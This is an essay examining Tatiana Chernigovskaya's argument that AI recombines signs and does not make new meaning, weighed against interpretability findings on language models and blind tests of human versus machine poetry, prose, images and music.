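# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on whether artificial intelligence can be creative, make art or show genius

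## Who Chernigovskaya is and what she means by creation

Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a Russian neurolinguist who studies how the brain produces and understands language. She works at St Petersburg University and is one of the best-known speakers on science in Russia, where she often discusses artificial intelligence and art in her lectures and interviews. She holds that creating means making new meaning, and that machines do not yet do this, however skilful their output. Her criticism now focuses on generative models, AI systems that learn from existing texts, images or sound and produce new ones on request. But her account of human creation draws mostly on semiotics, the study of signs, and little on computing.

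She trained in both the humanities and biology. According to St Petersburg University's biographical page, she studied English philology there and specialised in experimental phonetics. Until 1998 she worked at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry, partly in a laboratory that studied how the two halves of the brain divide tasks. Her 1977 physiology thesis was on how people hear slow changes in the loudness of sounds and speech. Her 1993 doctoral dissertation, on the evolution of language and cognition, fell under both linguistics and physiology, and she holds doctorates in philology and in biology. At the university she started Russia's first master's programmes in psycholinguistics and cognitive studies, and by 2025 she was directing its Institute for Cognitive Studies. Her research covers reading, memory, decision-making, ambiguous sentences and the brains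 of simultaneous interpreters at work.

In February 2025 she received the 2024 OGANESSON Prize, which the physicist Yuri Oganessian founded together with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). JINR's *Outstanding scientists of Kazakhstan, Russia, and South Africa awarded OGANESSON-2024 Prize* (2025) cites her popularising of science and her work between neuroscience, linguistics and psychology. A month later, in St Petersburg University's interview *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), she said that nothing she had done in science qualified as a discovery. Although she knows laboratory research well, her theory of creation is a philosophical position, and she does not present it as an experimental result.

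### Signs, meanings and new worlds

She set out the theory in two 2021 essays in the philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii*. In the second, *More on Brain and Semiosis* (2021), she calls semiosis the main work of the brain. Semiosis is the making and reading of signs, and a sign is anything that stands for something else to somebody, such as a word, a gesture or a chord that listeners hear as mournful. Many signs rest on convention alone. In August 2026 she told an audience that people call spectacles "spectacles" because they agreed to, and could have called them an apple (NIA Nizhny Novgorod, *We Ought to Come to Our Senses*, 2026). Even naming something involves choice, because whoever uses a sign attends to the features of a thing that matter in the situation and ignores the rest, a point she takes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce.

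Three terms from the study of signs recur in her arguments. Syntax is how signs combine, which determines who bit whom in "the dog bit the man". Semantics is what the signs mean. Pragmatics is how people use them in a situation, as when a guest says the room is cold and the host shuts the window.

Chernigovskaya considers meaning far more important than structure. Her main evidence is that children can already understand meanings at two or three, but only work out syntax later. She also cites a 2019 estimate by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes of information in learning a language, and she notes that most of what a child learns is the meanings of words. This supports her view less than she suggests. It shows that vocabulary takes up more memory than grammar, which is unsurprising because there are far more words than rules, but a small set of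 rules can still be very important.

Chernigovskaya writes that the brain processes what arrives through the senses but also makes worlds that never existed before, among them mathematics, music, myth and dance. The earlier essay, *Neuroscience Search for Meaning* (2021), comes closest to defining creativity, describing it as the ability to make what has never yet been, by the power of thought and spirit alone. In her view, this ability, rather than the extra tens of billions of neurons, separates people from other animals.

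Novelty alone is not enough for creation, though. A hallucination is new too, and in the 2026 lecture she remarked that a hallucinated world is as solid to the person inside it as the ordinary world is to everyone else. A second requirement, which she states in the semiosis essay, rules it out as creation. One individual cannot produce meaning alone, because meaning always lies where a creator and a recipient meet, and the meeting succeeds only if the two have a comparable cultural and intellectual background. If her position is to hold up, "new meaning" therefore has to be a sense that was not there before and that a recipient can grasp. Its opposite is recombination, which means rearranging patterns already present in earlier works.

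Plenty of work that people now admire baffled its first audience, which raises the question of who has to grasp it. Chernigovskaya replies that complex meaning takes preparation to understand. She borrows an example from the art historian Viktoria Markova, who said that a baroque master painted loosely and left things unfinished for connoisseurs, but painted in such detail for everyone else that a viewer could count the hairs. Chernigovskaya comments that the further people are from understanding a picture, the more readily accurate detail satisfies them. In later interviews she calls what the connoisseur has "acumen", an expert's trained ability to judge a work, or a patient, at a glance without being able to state the rule.

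### Art as a way of feeling out the world

If brains make meanings, art is the best record of how they do it. Chernigovskaya describes art as "feeling out" the world, as a hand explores an object in the dark, rather than copying it. She means a mental and emotional effort to grasp what is there.

She reads the history of painting as an inventory of these efforts. Baroque painters pick out the centre of interest with a beam of light. Surrealists play with combinations that do not exist. Other painters describe the world in geometrical shapes or give up recognisable shapes altogether, and Kazimir Malevich's Black Square squeezes all forms and colours into one figure. Composers and poets play with time, choreographers and architects with gravity and space. She writes that an attentive observer can see in these styles a register of the ways the brain works with meaning.

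Surrealism is on that list, and she describes it as a kind of recombination, so rearranging old material cannot by itself disqualify a work. The test must be whether the new arrangement has a meaning that its parts lacked. She makes a similar point about quotation in modern art, where the same object can belong to a low style in one setting and count as conceptual art in another. Only its use differs, which makes this a matter of pragmatics as much as semantics.

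Chernigovskaya's inventory of styles is thin as art history. Patrons, churches, pigments and dealers all influenced how styles changed, but she credits the brain with nearly everything. She does mention that baroque painters worked for different publics, though she treats this as a difference in what each public's mind could handle. The inventory is better read as a list of things people have proved able to do with pictures and sounds. Such a list is still useful, and it doesn't require every style to match some operation in the brain.

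The baroque is especially important to Chernigovskaya's thinking. The word probably comes from the Portuguese for an irregular pearl, and a pearl needs something foreign, a grain of sand, to form. She argues that great art is also often born "not by the rules", when an artist makes a mistake or takes a risk with a rule. She also compares the brain to baroque painting because, she says, it picks faces and objects out of the dark as Caravaggio did and is always in motion, whereas Renaissance painting is static and clear. This is an analogy, and she offers no measurements to show that the brain is more like baroque painting than Renaissance painting. Her claim about rules is more modest, since she says only "often", and more plausible, though it leaves out artists who do great work within strict rules, as Bach did in his fugues.

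Chernigovskaya ends her semiosis essay with the words "Art is compressed time. Compressed thought," just after mentioning the "complex simplicity" of which the Georgian composer Giya Kancheli spoke. In her 2026 lecture she goes a little further and says that understanding is compression, in which a text is reduced to what it is about in the end. The two remarks do not quite fit together, since in the essay the artist does the compressing and in the lecture the reader does. One way to join them is to say that a poet compresses a good deal of experience into a few lines, and a reader who understands the poem can tell what purpose the compression served. Compression alone can't explain what makes something art, though, since a plot summary compresses a novel and nobody considers it a greater work of art.

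### What she owes to Lotman and Brodsky

The idea that meaning needs two parties comes from Yuri Lotman (1922–1993), the literary scholar who founded the Tartu-Moscow school of semiotics. Lotman compared a text to a seed that contains a programme for its future growth. The text is never fully determined, so later readers can find things in it that the author did not knowingly put there. Chernigovskaya sums this up by saying that a text knows more than its author, and repeats Lotman's phrase for it, the "self-growing logos".

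Lotman also applied the idea of dialogue to the brain. He thought that the two hemispheres use different "languages" that can't be fully translated into each other, and that thought arises from the exchange between them. This was close to Chernigovskaya's own early work on brain asymmetry. Sanna (2025), in *Dialogical structure of the brain and the ternary system of the mind*, credits her with taking up Lotman's framework and stressing the productive role of "noise" in it, meaning the friction that the mismatch between the hemispheres creates. The image of the grain of sand in the pearl expresses much the same idea.

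Chernigovskaya also draws on the poet Joseph Brodsky. Her semiosis essay opens with his lines about a train bound for a point B that does not exist. She quotes his Nobel lecture at some length. Brodsky said in it that a poet is the means by which a language exists, and that a person writes a poem because the language prompts or simply dictates the next line. He also called writing verse a colossal accelerator of consciousness. Chernigovskaya finds it striking that Terrence Deacon, a biologist who studies how language and the brain evolved together, arrived at the similar view that language "occupied" the brain.

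If the text knows more than the author, and the language dictates the line, then a good part of what is new in a poem did not come from the poet's intentions. That is hard to reconcile with creation "by the power of thought alone". She reserves interpretation for human beings. Art, she writes, is always interpretation, different every time and always somebody's own. The poet may not have invented the line but chose it over others, presumably because it meant something. On this reading, the creative act lies at least as much in recognising a meaning as in generating the words.

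### Why she doubts that measurement will find creativity

According to Chernigovskaya, most experimental neuroscientists assumed that they would understand consciousness once they knew the properties of neurons and how they interact. She thinks this approach will fail for the higher functions, including creativity. She objects to the method and is not proposing an immaterial soul as the alternative. In the baroque essay, she writes that there are no serious grounds to deny that neural networks give rise to all mental phenomena.

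Part of it concerns what people can learn from a measurement. If a laboratory shows that the brain produces a certain pattern of activity during a certain task, it may be unclear which question that answers. The natural sciences bring "microscopes and telescopes", which show neither meanings nor qualia, the philosophers' term for what experience feels like from the inside, such as how red looks to the person seeing it.

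Her other reasons are more practical. Researchers are ethically limited in what they may do inside a human brain, so they run the most detailed experiments on animals and extrapolate the results to humans, who can write music. Experience shapes each brain differently, so no two people have the same neural networks, and averaging over subjects removes the individuality that an account of creation would need. The same person may also solve the same problem differently on different days.

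Chernigovskaya gave an example in a 2024 interview for RIA Novosti, *Man may stop being the "king of nature"*. From a brain scan she could say that a person was very probably listening to music, but she could not say whether it was Mozart or Rammstein, and she could not imagine how anyone would. This goes too far, because a year earlier Ludovic Bellier and colleagues had reconstructed a recognisable Pink Floyd song from recordings of patients' brain activity, although they used electrodes on the surface of the brain and not a scanner. Her argument still holds, since identifying the song does not reveal what it means to the listener. But the example shows the risk of basing a point of principle on the current limits of instruments.

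Chernigovskaya proposes a sort of archaeology alongside measurement. Archaeologists infer what early minds could do from the tools they left behind, and researchers could study creativity in the same way by working back from paintings, scores and poems. She wants them to read creative people's letters and diaries, records of their conversations, and above all their drafts and sketches, which offer a glimpse of how a thought developed. In *The Brain and Its Self*, her 2026 book with the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, she also asks whether to search the brain for processes, as physicists would, or for "things", as biologists often do, according to the newspaper Troitsky Variant's review *What is my mind?* (2026).

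A crossed-out line in a draft shows that the poet changed their mind, but not why. Chernigovskaya complains that the same data on animal behaviour can be explained in a hundred different ways, and a sketchbook can also be explained in many ways.

In practice she is less hostile to instruments than her essays suggest. Her group records eye movements to follow how people read a text with different aims in mind, and she told RIA Novosti that nobody at her institute can defend a thesis on philosophical talk alone, without experimental results. In a talk that the university reported as *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain*, she drew on brain mapping of jazz musicians as they improvise. She called it serious laboratory data and concluded from it that creative thinking needs weaker control by focused attention and a larger role for the networks behind imagination.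 Those results help describe the state in which a musician improvises, but they don't explain why one phrase is worth hearing again and another is not, which is the question she cares about. In the March 2025 interview, she described what happens in the brain of someone writing poetry as "almost impossible to study, but we try".

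## Her contrast between recombining signs and making new meaning

Chernigovskaya makes her case against machine creation in remarks scattered over essays and talks. Put together as an argument, they run roughly like this:

1. To create is to make new meaning.
2. Making meaning takes semantics and pragmatics as well as syntax, a picture of the world, and someone who experiences that world.
3. AI has only syntax.
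4. So what AI produces is not creation in the full sense, however good it looks.

In a talk at a Russian Academy of Sciences conference on AI and consciousness, Chernigovskaya said that people "think semantically, pragmatically, and syntactically, whereas AI thinks only syntactically", according to St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya: The gap between AI and natural intelligence remains unbridged*. She added that artificial systems have no common sense, no society of their own and no body yet, and that they cannot build their own view of the world. She called "yet" the key word, so her conclusion describes today's machines and may not hold for later ones.

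### Writing like Mozart

The best-known version of the contrast is in her 2021 essay on semiosis. After describing game-playing programs whose moves struck experts as alien, she turns to art and writes that people now want to build something that will create worlds alongside them or even in their place. On the surface, she writes, this looks like a pupil's exercise in writing like Mozart, Dürer or Pushkin and playing at unthinkable speed without a technical slip. With some progress, she says, programs will do this "better" than people if one reduces art to technique and removes personality, soul, mind and interpretation, everything "human, all too human".

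She conceded a lot by granting that machines would outdo people at style, and she did so the year before chatbots and image generators reached the general public. Machines' displays of skill since then therefore don't refute her.

The portrait *The Next Rembrandt* is a good test of what she granted. In *Creativity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Anastasiya Kriman (2025) describes how a team from Microsoft, Delft University of Technology and two Dutch museums used software to analyse the facial geometry, composition, palette and brushwork in 346 of Rembrandt's works. The software then generated a new portrait, which Kriman considers visually indistinguishable from a real Rembrandt. Kriman asks what is unique about the creative act if an algorithm can capture a style. Chernigovskaya could answer that Rembrandt developed his style while trying to show something about a face, whereas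 the software started from 346 of his finished works.

Her list of what one would have to remove is less satisfactory. If "soul" is part of what she means by art, machines are excluded by definition. A more useful question is what a personality does in a work, such as giving the composer a reason to break off a phrase early. She also applies this standard to people, remarking in the same passage that human performers have been heading for extreme speed and technique too. By that standard, a pianist who offers only speed is in the same category as the machine.

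In October 2026 Elena Yampolskaya, an adviser to the Russian president, called a neural network's version of the second volume of *Dead Souls*, which Gogol burned shortly before he died, a "naive attempt" at his style, according to Moskva 24's *Yampolskaya Says AI Does Not Threaten Talented Authors* (2026). The broadcaster Channel Five reported that she also likened neural networks to people who parody great writers. That comparison gives neural networks more credit than it seems to, because a good parodist notices what a writer does too often and judges it by exaggerating it, which is already a way of making meaning.

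### Does AI have only syntax?

A system that had only syntax, in the ordinary sense, would have no basis for ranking "the dog bit the man" above "the theorem bit the man", since both are grammatical. Language models clearly can distinguish such sentences, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have looked inside one to see how.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, then suppressed or strengthened them and watched how the output changed.

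The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for oppositeness, while other features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They also asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing its "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

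Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as evidence of "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". That description is generous, since the tests show only that the model represents relations between concepts partly independently of any one language, and that its answers depend on those relations. Still, such relations are a good part of what linguists study as semantics, so the claim that AI has only syntax is false in the ordinary sense of "semantics".

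A broader sense comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People pass in notes in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes and pass out replies so good that everyone outside thinks he understands Chinese. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, handles symbols by formal rules without understanding them. On this view, Anthropic's features are just more rule-following, and no discovery about how a model is organised could show otherwise.

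Chernigovskaya can fall back on this position, but it fits badly with her view that networks of neurons give rise to all mental phenomena. A single neuron understands no more Russian than the man in the Chinese room understands Chinese. If neurons that obey physical laws can together produce meaning, following rules can't be what stops a machine from doing so. She needs a difference between brains and machines that would explain it, and her candidates are a picture of the world, a body, and experience, which she thinks machines lack.

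### Understanding as compression

Chernigovskaya returned to the picture of the world in her August 2026 lecture in Nizhny Novgorod. Citing the philosopher of consciousness David Chalmers, she distinguished thinking from understanding, which she equates with compression. She argued that AI has learned from human texts but has no real picture of the world, although good training lets it behave as if it had one. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod's second report on the lecture, *I Know Several People with Perfect Memory Who Are Very Unintelligent* (2026), this weakness appears when a system has to transfer knowledge between fields or relate it to the physical world.

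Compression is an awkward standard of understanding for someone who wants to exclude machines. In information theory, if a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the best code based on that model uses −log₂ *p* bits for the word. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a language model consists largely of raising the probability it gives to the words that actually come next, which shortens the code. If compression were all there is to understanding, language models would understand text extremely well.

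She must mean compression that involves judging what is important, as when someone says what a novel is about and leaves out nearly everything else. A zip file also shrinks a novel, but it preserves the full text. Language models now write serviceable summaries too, so that ability alone no longer separates them from people. A difference may remain in why anything matters, since a tenant who reduces a long letter to "they are evicting us" has a home to lose.

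The words "as if" raise a similar problem. Chernigovskaya's tests, transfer between fields and contact with the physical world, are good because people can measure the results. But a system can meet them to different degrees, and one that did well on both would have a picture of the world by her standard. The Dallas experiment already suggests that there is something behind the appearance, since the model used an intermediate step about Texas.

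Chernigovskaya may not think cognition requires biology. In the lecture she asked whether cognition must have a biological basis and whether it could arise in non-biological systems. NIA Nizhny Novgorod gives her view as "most likely, yes", but it is unclear which question she was answering. She then said that people should be more modest about what forms of life they would recognise, which better fits a yes to the second question.

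### A rhyme planned before the line

A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. The Anthropic team expected it to write verse by improvising, adding whatever fit the words so far and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line, but they found that it worked differently.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word also influenced the words before it, because the "rabbit" features strengthened features that lead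 to comparisons, and so to "like a". The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. Later work on other models is mixed:

- Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the rhymes of 23 open models by adjusting their activity at the end of the first line. One model had ended a line about a bird with "where true joy will sing". Steered towards another rhyme, it changed course several words earlier and ended with "bathed in a golden light".
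- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counted something as planning only if it also shaped the words leading up to the goal. Their Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote towards it.
- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no rhyme plan at the line break in four small models. A word injected there usually just became the first word of the next line and left the rhyme alone.

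Model size probably explains part of the disagreement, since *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. Method also matters, because Jacopin looked for the plan at the line break, while Maar and colleagues used either the line break or the word before it, whichever worked better for each model.

So at least some models can choose how a line will end and then write towards that ending, as many people do when they write verse. That rules out the simplest account of recombination, in which a machine strings signs together without planning ahead. It is not evidence either way about whether a model experiences anything when it searches for a rhyme, since a chess program also works towards a goal and few people think it feels suspense.

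A plan to use a word also doesn't include a reason to want that word. When researchers injected "green" into the model, it wrote the line "who tried to be helpful and green" in a comic verse about a bot named Claude. It would be unfair to blame the model for a word the researchers forced on it, but a poet who found that word in their head would probably have crossed it out.

### Which kind of creativity she denies to machines

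The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) she defined them by how the new idea comes about:

- **Combinational** creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
- **Exploratory** creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds things there that nobody had found. A composer who writes a new fugue is exploring.
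- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. Composers who gave up writing in a key did this.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, argued that AI can model all three forms of creativity, and that whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. She also used Chernigovskaya's example, writing that there was no guarantee that engineers would ever produce a new Shakespeare or a "neo-Mozart", though they had come closer to the Mozart than most people imagined.

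Chernigovskaya accepts that machines are capable of combinational creativity. Writing like Mozart is exploratory, because it means finding new pieces within a style he established, and she expects programs to be "better" at it. The strange moves in chess and go are also exploratory, since the rules stayed the same. She seems to exclude only transformational creativity, which fits her fondness for art made "not by the rules".

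Boden's kinds of creativity fit Chernigovskaya's contrast poorly, though, because they describe how an idea arises, whereas she wants to know whether it means anything to whoever produced it. It is often hard to tell a changed conceptual space from an unexplored corner of a larger one, so a rule that machines cannot transform a space would be difficult to apply. She also counts surrealism as art, although it mostly combines existing elements. And a program that altered the rules of harmony at random would transform the space without creating anything she would recognise as music.

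What she denies to machines is closer to another part of Boden's account. Boden's essay for the philosophy magazine IAI describes creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and in 1998 she predicted that judging ideas would be harder for AI than generating them. Chernigovskaya could accept that prediction almost unchanged, but she would add that judging well in art requires someone who cares about the result.

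### The reader's share in the meaning

The hardest objection to this contrast comes from her own theory. She holds that meaning arises in the encounter between maker and recipient, and she follows Lotman in saying that a text can mean more than its author knew. Suppose a widow reads a machine's poem about a coat in a hallway and sees something about her loss that she had never put into words. She has grasped a new meaning. If a text can go beyond what its author had in mind, perhaps it can do so even when the author had nothing in mind.

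The best reply is that a meeting needs a writer as well as a reader. A reader who puzzles over an odd word in Pushkin assumes he chose it over other words, and she keeps looking because there may be a reason she hasn't found. If she looks behind a machine's poem, she will find a training process and, further back, the many people whose sentences went into it. The meaning she found in the poem is real, but she made it, with some help from those people. The machine deserves no more credit for it than a cloud does for a face someone sees in it.

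Ilya Kachai (2025), a philosopher at Siberian Federal University, defends the same distinction in *The Pseudo-creativity of Pseudo-intelligence*. He argues that neural networks mechanically combine fragments of digitised human work and have no artistic intention or authorial meaning of their own. He thinks people who believe in machine creativity confuse combination with creation. However, his definition of creation is strict. It must be free, inspired, unpredictable, original, valuable and highly accomplished, and must also further the creator's moral development, a requirement that would exclude many good poems by spiteful people.

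With this reply, one can still claim that the machine didn't mean anything, but no longer that the poem is meaningless. The reply also implies that some users are artists. Someone who asks for fifty poems and picks out the meaningful one has recognised a meaning, which is a large part of creating on Chernigovskaya's own account. In *Between Insight and Algorithm*, the media scholar Svetlana Urazova (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with the person setting the goal, the context and the criteria of meaning, and the AI in a subordinate role.

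Kriman would share the credit more widely. She rightly points out that human creation has always borrowed, combined and transformed existing work, and she sees art made with AI as a dialogue between the programmer, the user and the system. But a system can take part in a work without creating it, as a piano does in a piano sonata.

A language model can select a rhyme before it begins a line, which a piano never does. Language models are now too different from pianos for that comparison to settle the argument, so Chernigovskaya's remaining argument rests on experience. She told the Academy conference that people will face a moral crisis "of unimaginable proportions" once machines acquire qualia. But she also holds that scientific instruments cannot show qualia, so she has no way to tell when machines have acquired them.

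## Whether people can tell machine-made art from human art

In March 2025 an interviewer asked Chernigovskaya whether she could tell a person's drawing, story or piece of music from a machine's. According to St Petersburg University, she called this a challenging task. She said she had asked leading art historians whether they could tell a Caravaggio by eye from a perfect copy that looked almost "better" than the original, without X-rays, infrared or analysis of the canvas or paint. They said of course they could, and thought it strange that she asked. When she asked how, they answered, "I can just see it."

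She infers that they have acumen, which she says comes from firsthand experience and not from teachers or textbooks. She compares this to medicine, where all doctors study the same textbooks but patients still look for a good doctor. A brilliant diagnostician, she says, observes a patient and sees what is wrong when nobody else can. She considers such skills among the finest people have and says AI has not yet mastered them.

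This is an odd reply to a question about AI, since she told the art historians that it made no difference whether a person or a machine had made the copy. She also can't mean "perfect" strictly, because nobody could see a difference between the original and a copy that matched it in every visible respect. Her claim must be that real copies always have faults that a trained eye can find. That is possible, but she reports only that the experts were confident and describes no blind trial.

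### How far to trust the expert eye

Experts have made mistakes just as confidently. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a former director of the Mauritshuis in The Hague and a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared a newly surfaced *Supper at Emmaus* to be a masterpiece by Vermeer. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren had recently made it. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam acquired the picture. Van Meegeren confessed only in 1945, after the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling another of his "Vermeers" to Hermann Göring. Some scholars had suspected that the young Vermeer learned from Italian painting, and van Meegeren gave Bredius the evidence he had hoped to see, a composition that drew heavily on Caravaggio.

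Bredius's mistake shows a weakness in the parallel with medicine, though one famous mistake doesn't make acumen worthless, and he had no original to compare the picture with. A diagnostician often finds out within days whether a guess was right, because the test results come back or the patient gets worse. An art historian who attributes a painting may never find out, and people learn much less from experience when nobody corrects them.

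Caravaggio is a risky example because specialists disagree about which paintings are his. A *Judith Beheading Holofernes* turned up in a French attic in 2014, and a Toulouse auction house prepared to sell it as a Caravaggio. A post on Oxford University Press's blog says that other specialists have repeatedly challenged or dismissed the attribution. *The Lute Player* exists in three versions. Oscar Holland of CNN writes that art historians broadly accept two of them and consider the third, from Badminton House in England, a copy. The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy* (2025) reports that software trained on Caravaggio's style gave an 85.7% probability that he painted the third one too. How far to trust either the software or a historian's glance depends on how well each does on pictures whose authorship is certain.

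Even if experts spotted every copy, that would show little about creation. A copyist takes the composition, the light and the faces from Caravaggio, so an expert who spots the copy has only identified who painted it. To test whether a machine's own work looks different, people have to judge new works without knowing who made them.

St Petersburg University reports that at the Academy of Sciences conference, Chernigovskaya cited an AI-made photograph that had won a prestigious professional competition as one sign that machines were encroaching on art and intuition. She didn't say which photograph it was, and its value as evidence depends on whether the jury knew it was AI-made. If they took it for an ordinary photograph, they may have admired someone for being in the right place to capture a moment that never happened. Praise from jurors who knew would be a greater compliment to the machine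 and to whoever selected the picture, because they were judging it purely as an image.

Chernigovskaya also said that people find it increasingly difficult to tell a computer's imitation from the truth. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she said in her August 2026 lecture that spotting fakes now takes serious expertise, though she was talking about information, not art. Since she doesn't claim that everyone can tell the difference, the most relevant tests of her argument compare experts with other people.

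### Poems and prose

The best-known blind test of poetry, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), used only non-expert readers. They read poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets and judged which were which. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements. Readers also rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

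Readers who saw no difference would have scored about 50%. These readers scored reliably lower, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human ones for a machine's incoherence. Davis (2024) criticizes the machine's poems in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. The readers' preference for them doesn't contradict him. It resembles what Chernigovskaya says about baroque painting, where people who don't understand a picture are content with accurate detail.

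*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of experts and lay readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

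The researchers first gave the models only a prompt with sample passages and a description of the author's style. For 30 of the authors, they then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage.

| Question and model | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
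| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The study mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are the inverse. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or (*p*/(1 − *p*))². An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the machine's passage in 74% of comparisons. The percentages for the prompted models come from applying this formula to the published ratios, while Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned models directly.

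The results for the prompted models are good evidence that acumen exists. The trained writers saw something that general readers missed, and they agreed with one another much more often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the trained writers reached 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, while general readers reached about 0.1 on both. Clichés were one of the signs that a text was machine-made.

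After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers agreed with one another even more about quality, at 0.67, but they more often preferred the machine's passage. What they considered good writing was no longer a sign that a person had written it. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The study asked readers which passage they preferred, not who had written it, but Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Both the writers and the models worked from a detailed description of a real passage by the author they were imitating, which is a more important limit for Chernigovskaya's purposes. That author had already decided what happened in the passage and, to a large extent, why it was worth telling. Chernigovskaya granted in 2021 that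 machines would do better than people at style, and this experiment mostly confirms this.

### Pictures

Tests with pictures have had mixed results on how much expertise helps. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) found that people who weren't artists could not tell human art from AI images, professional artists did better, and experienced experts did best. The experts explained their choices by pointing to features that were physically impossible in a given medium and to mistakes that a professional would avoid. These explanations are more informative than "I can just see it", but the clues may not work for long, since developers can train such mistakes out of later models.

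In *ArtBrain* (2024), people tried to tell 25 human works from 25 made by a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. They were right 53.8% of the time, and the best score was 80%. Only 16% of respondents recognised one of the images as machine-made. Knowing about AI images helped, but people who knew a lot about human art and little about AI images did badly. The researchers' own software got 49 of the 50 right.

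Chernigovskaya could fairly reply that these art lovers had the wrong firsthand experience, because they had looked at plenty of paintings but few machine images. But acumen would then mean familiarity with image generators. Someone who has learned the typical features of a particular generator's pictures can recognise them without having any view on whether they mean anything. Software can learn those features too, and in this test it did so better than people.

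### Music

The most quoted figure on music comes from Deezer (2025), a streaming company that promotes its own tool for detecting AI music. Deezer announced that 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries couldn't tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. The figure is hard to interpret because Deezer doesn't say how it scored the answers. If listeners had to be right about all three songs, someone tossing a coin for each would fail 87.5% of the time, which would make the 97% much less striking.

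Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted online with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno, and analysed answers from 308 listeners. When the pairing was random, listeners who named one song as the machine's were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs also had lyrics. These figures somewhat overstate the listeners' accuracy, because they exclude the 43% of all answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't say", which were always wrong.

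Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because the listener isn't distracted by larger differences, such as those between metal and pop, and can attend to details such as a synthetic-sounding voice. Chernigovskaya's art historians would have the same advantage with the original and the copy side by side.

Other things being equal, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years also had better odds of a right answer, about three and a half times those of people who had played for less than a year. Formal musical education brought no such benefit. This is the best support in any of these tests for her view that acumen comes from practice and not from textbooks. But the comments that went with better identification focused on vocals and technical aspects, and a listener can notice a badly synthesised voice without learning much about whether the song expresses anything.

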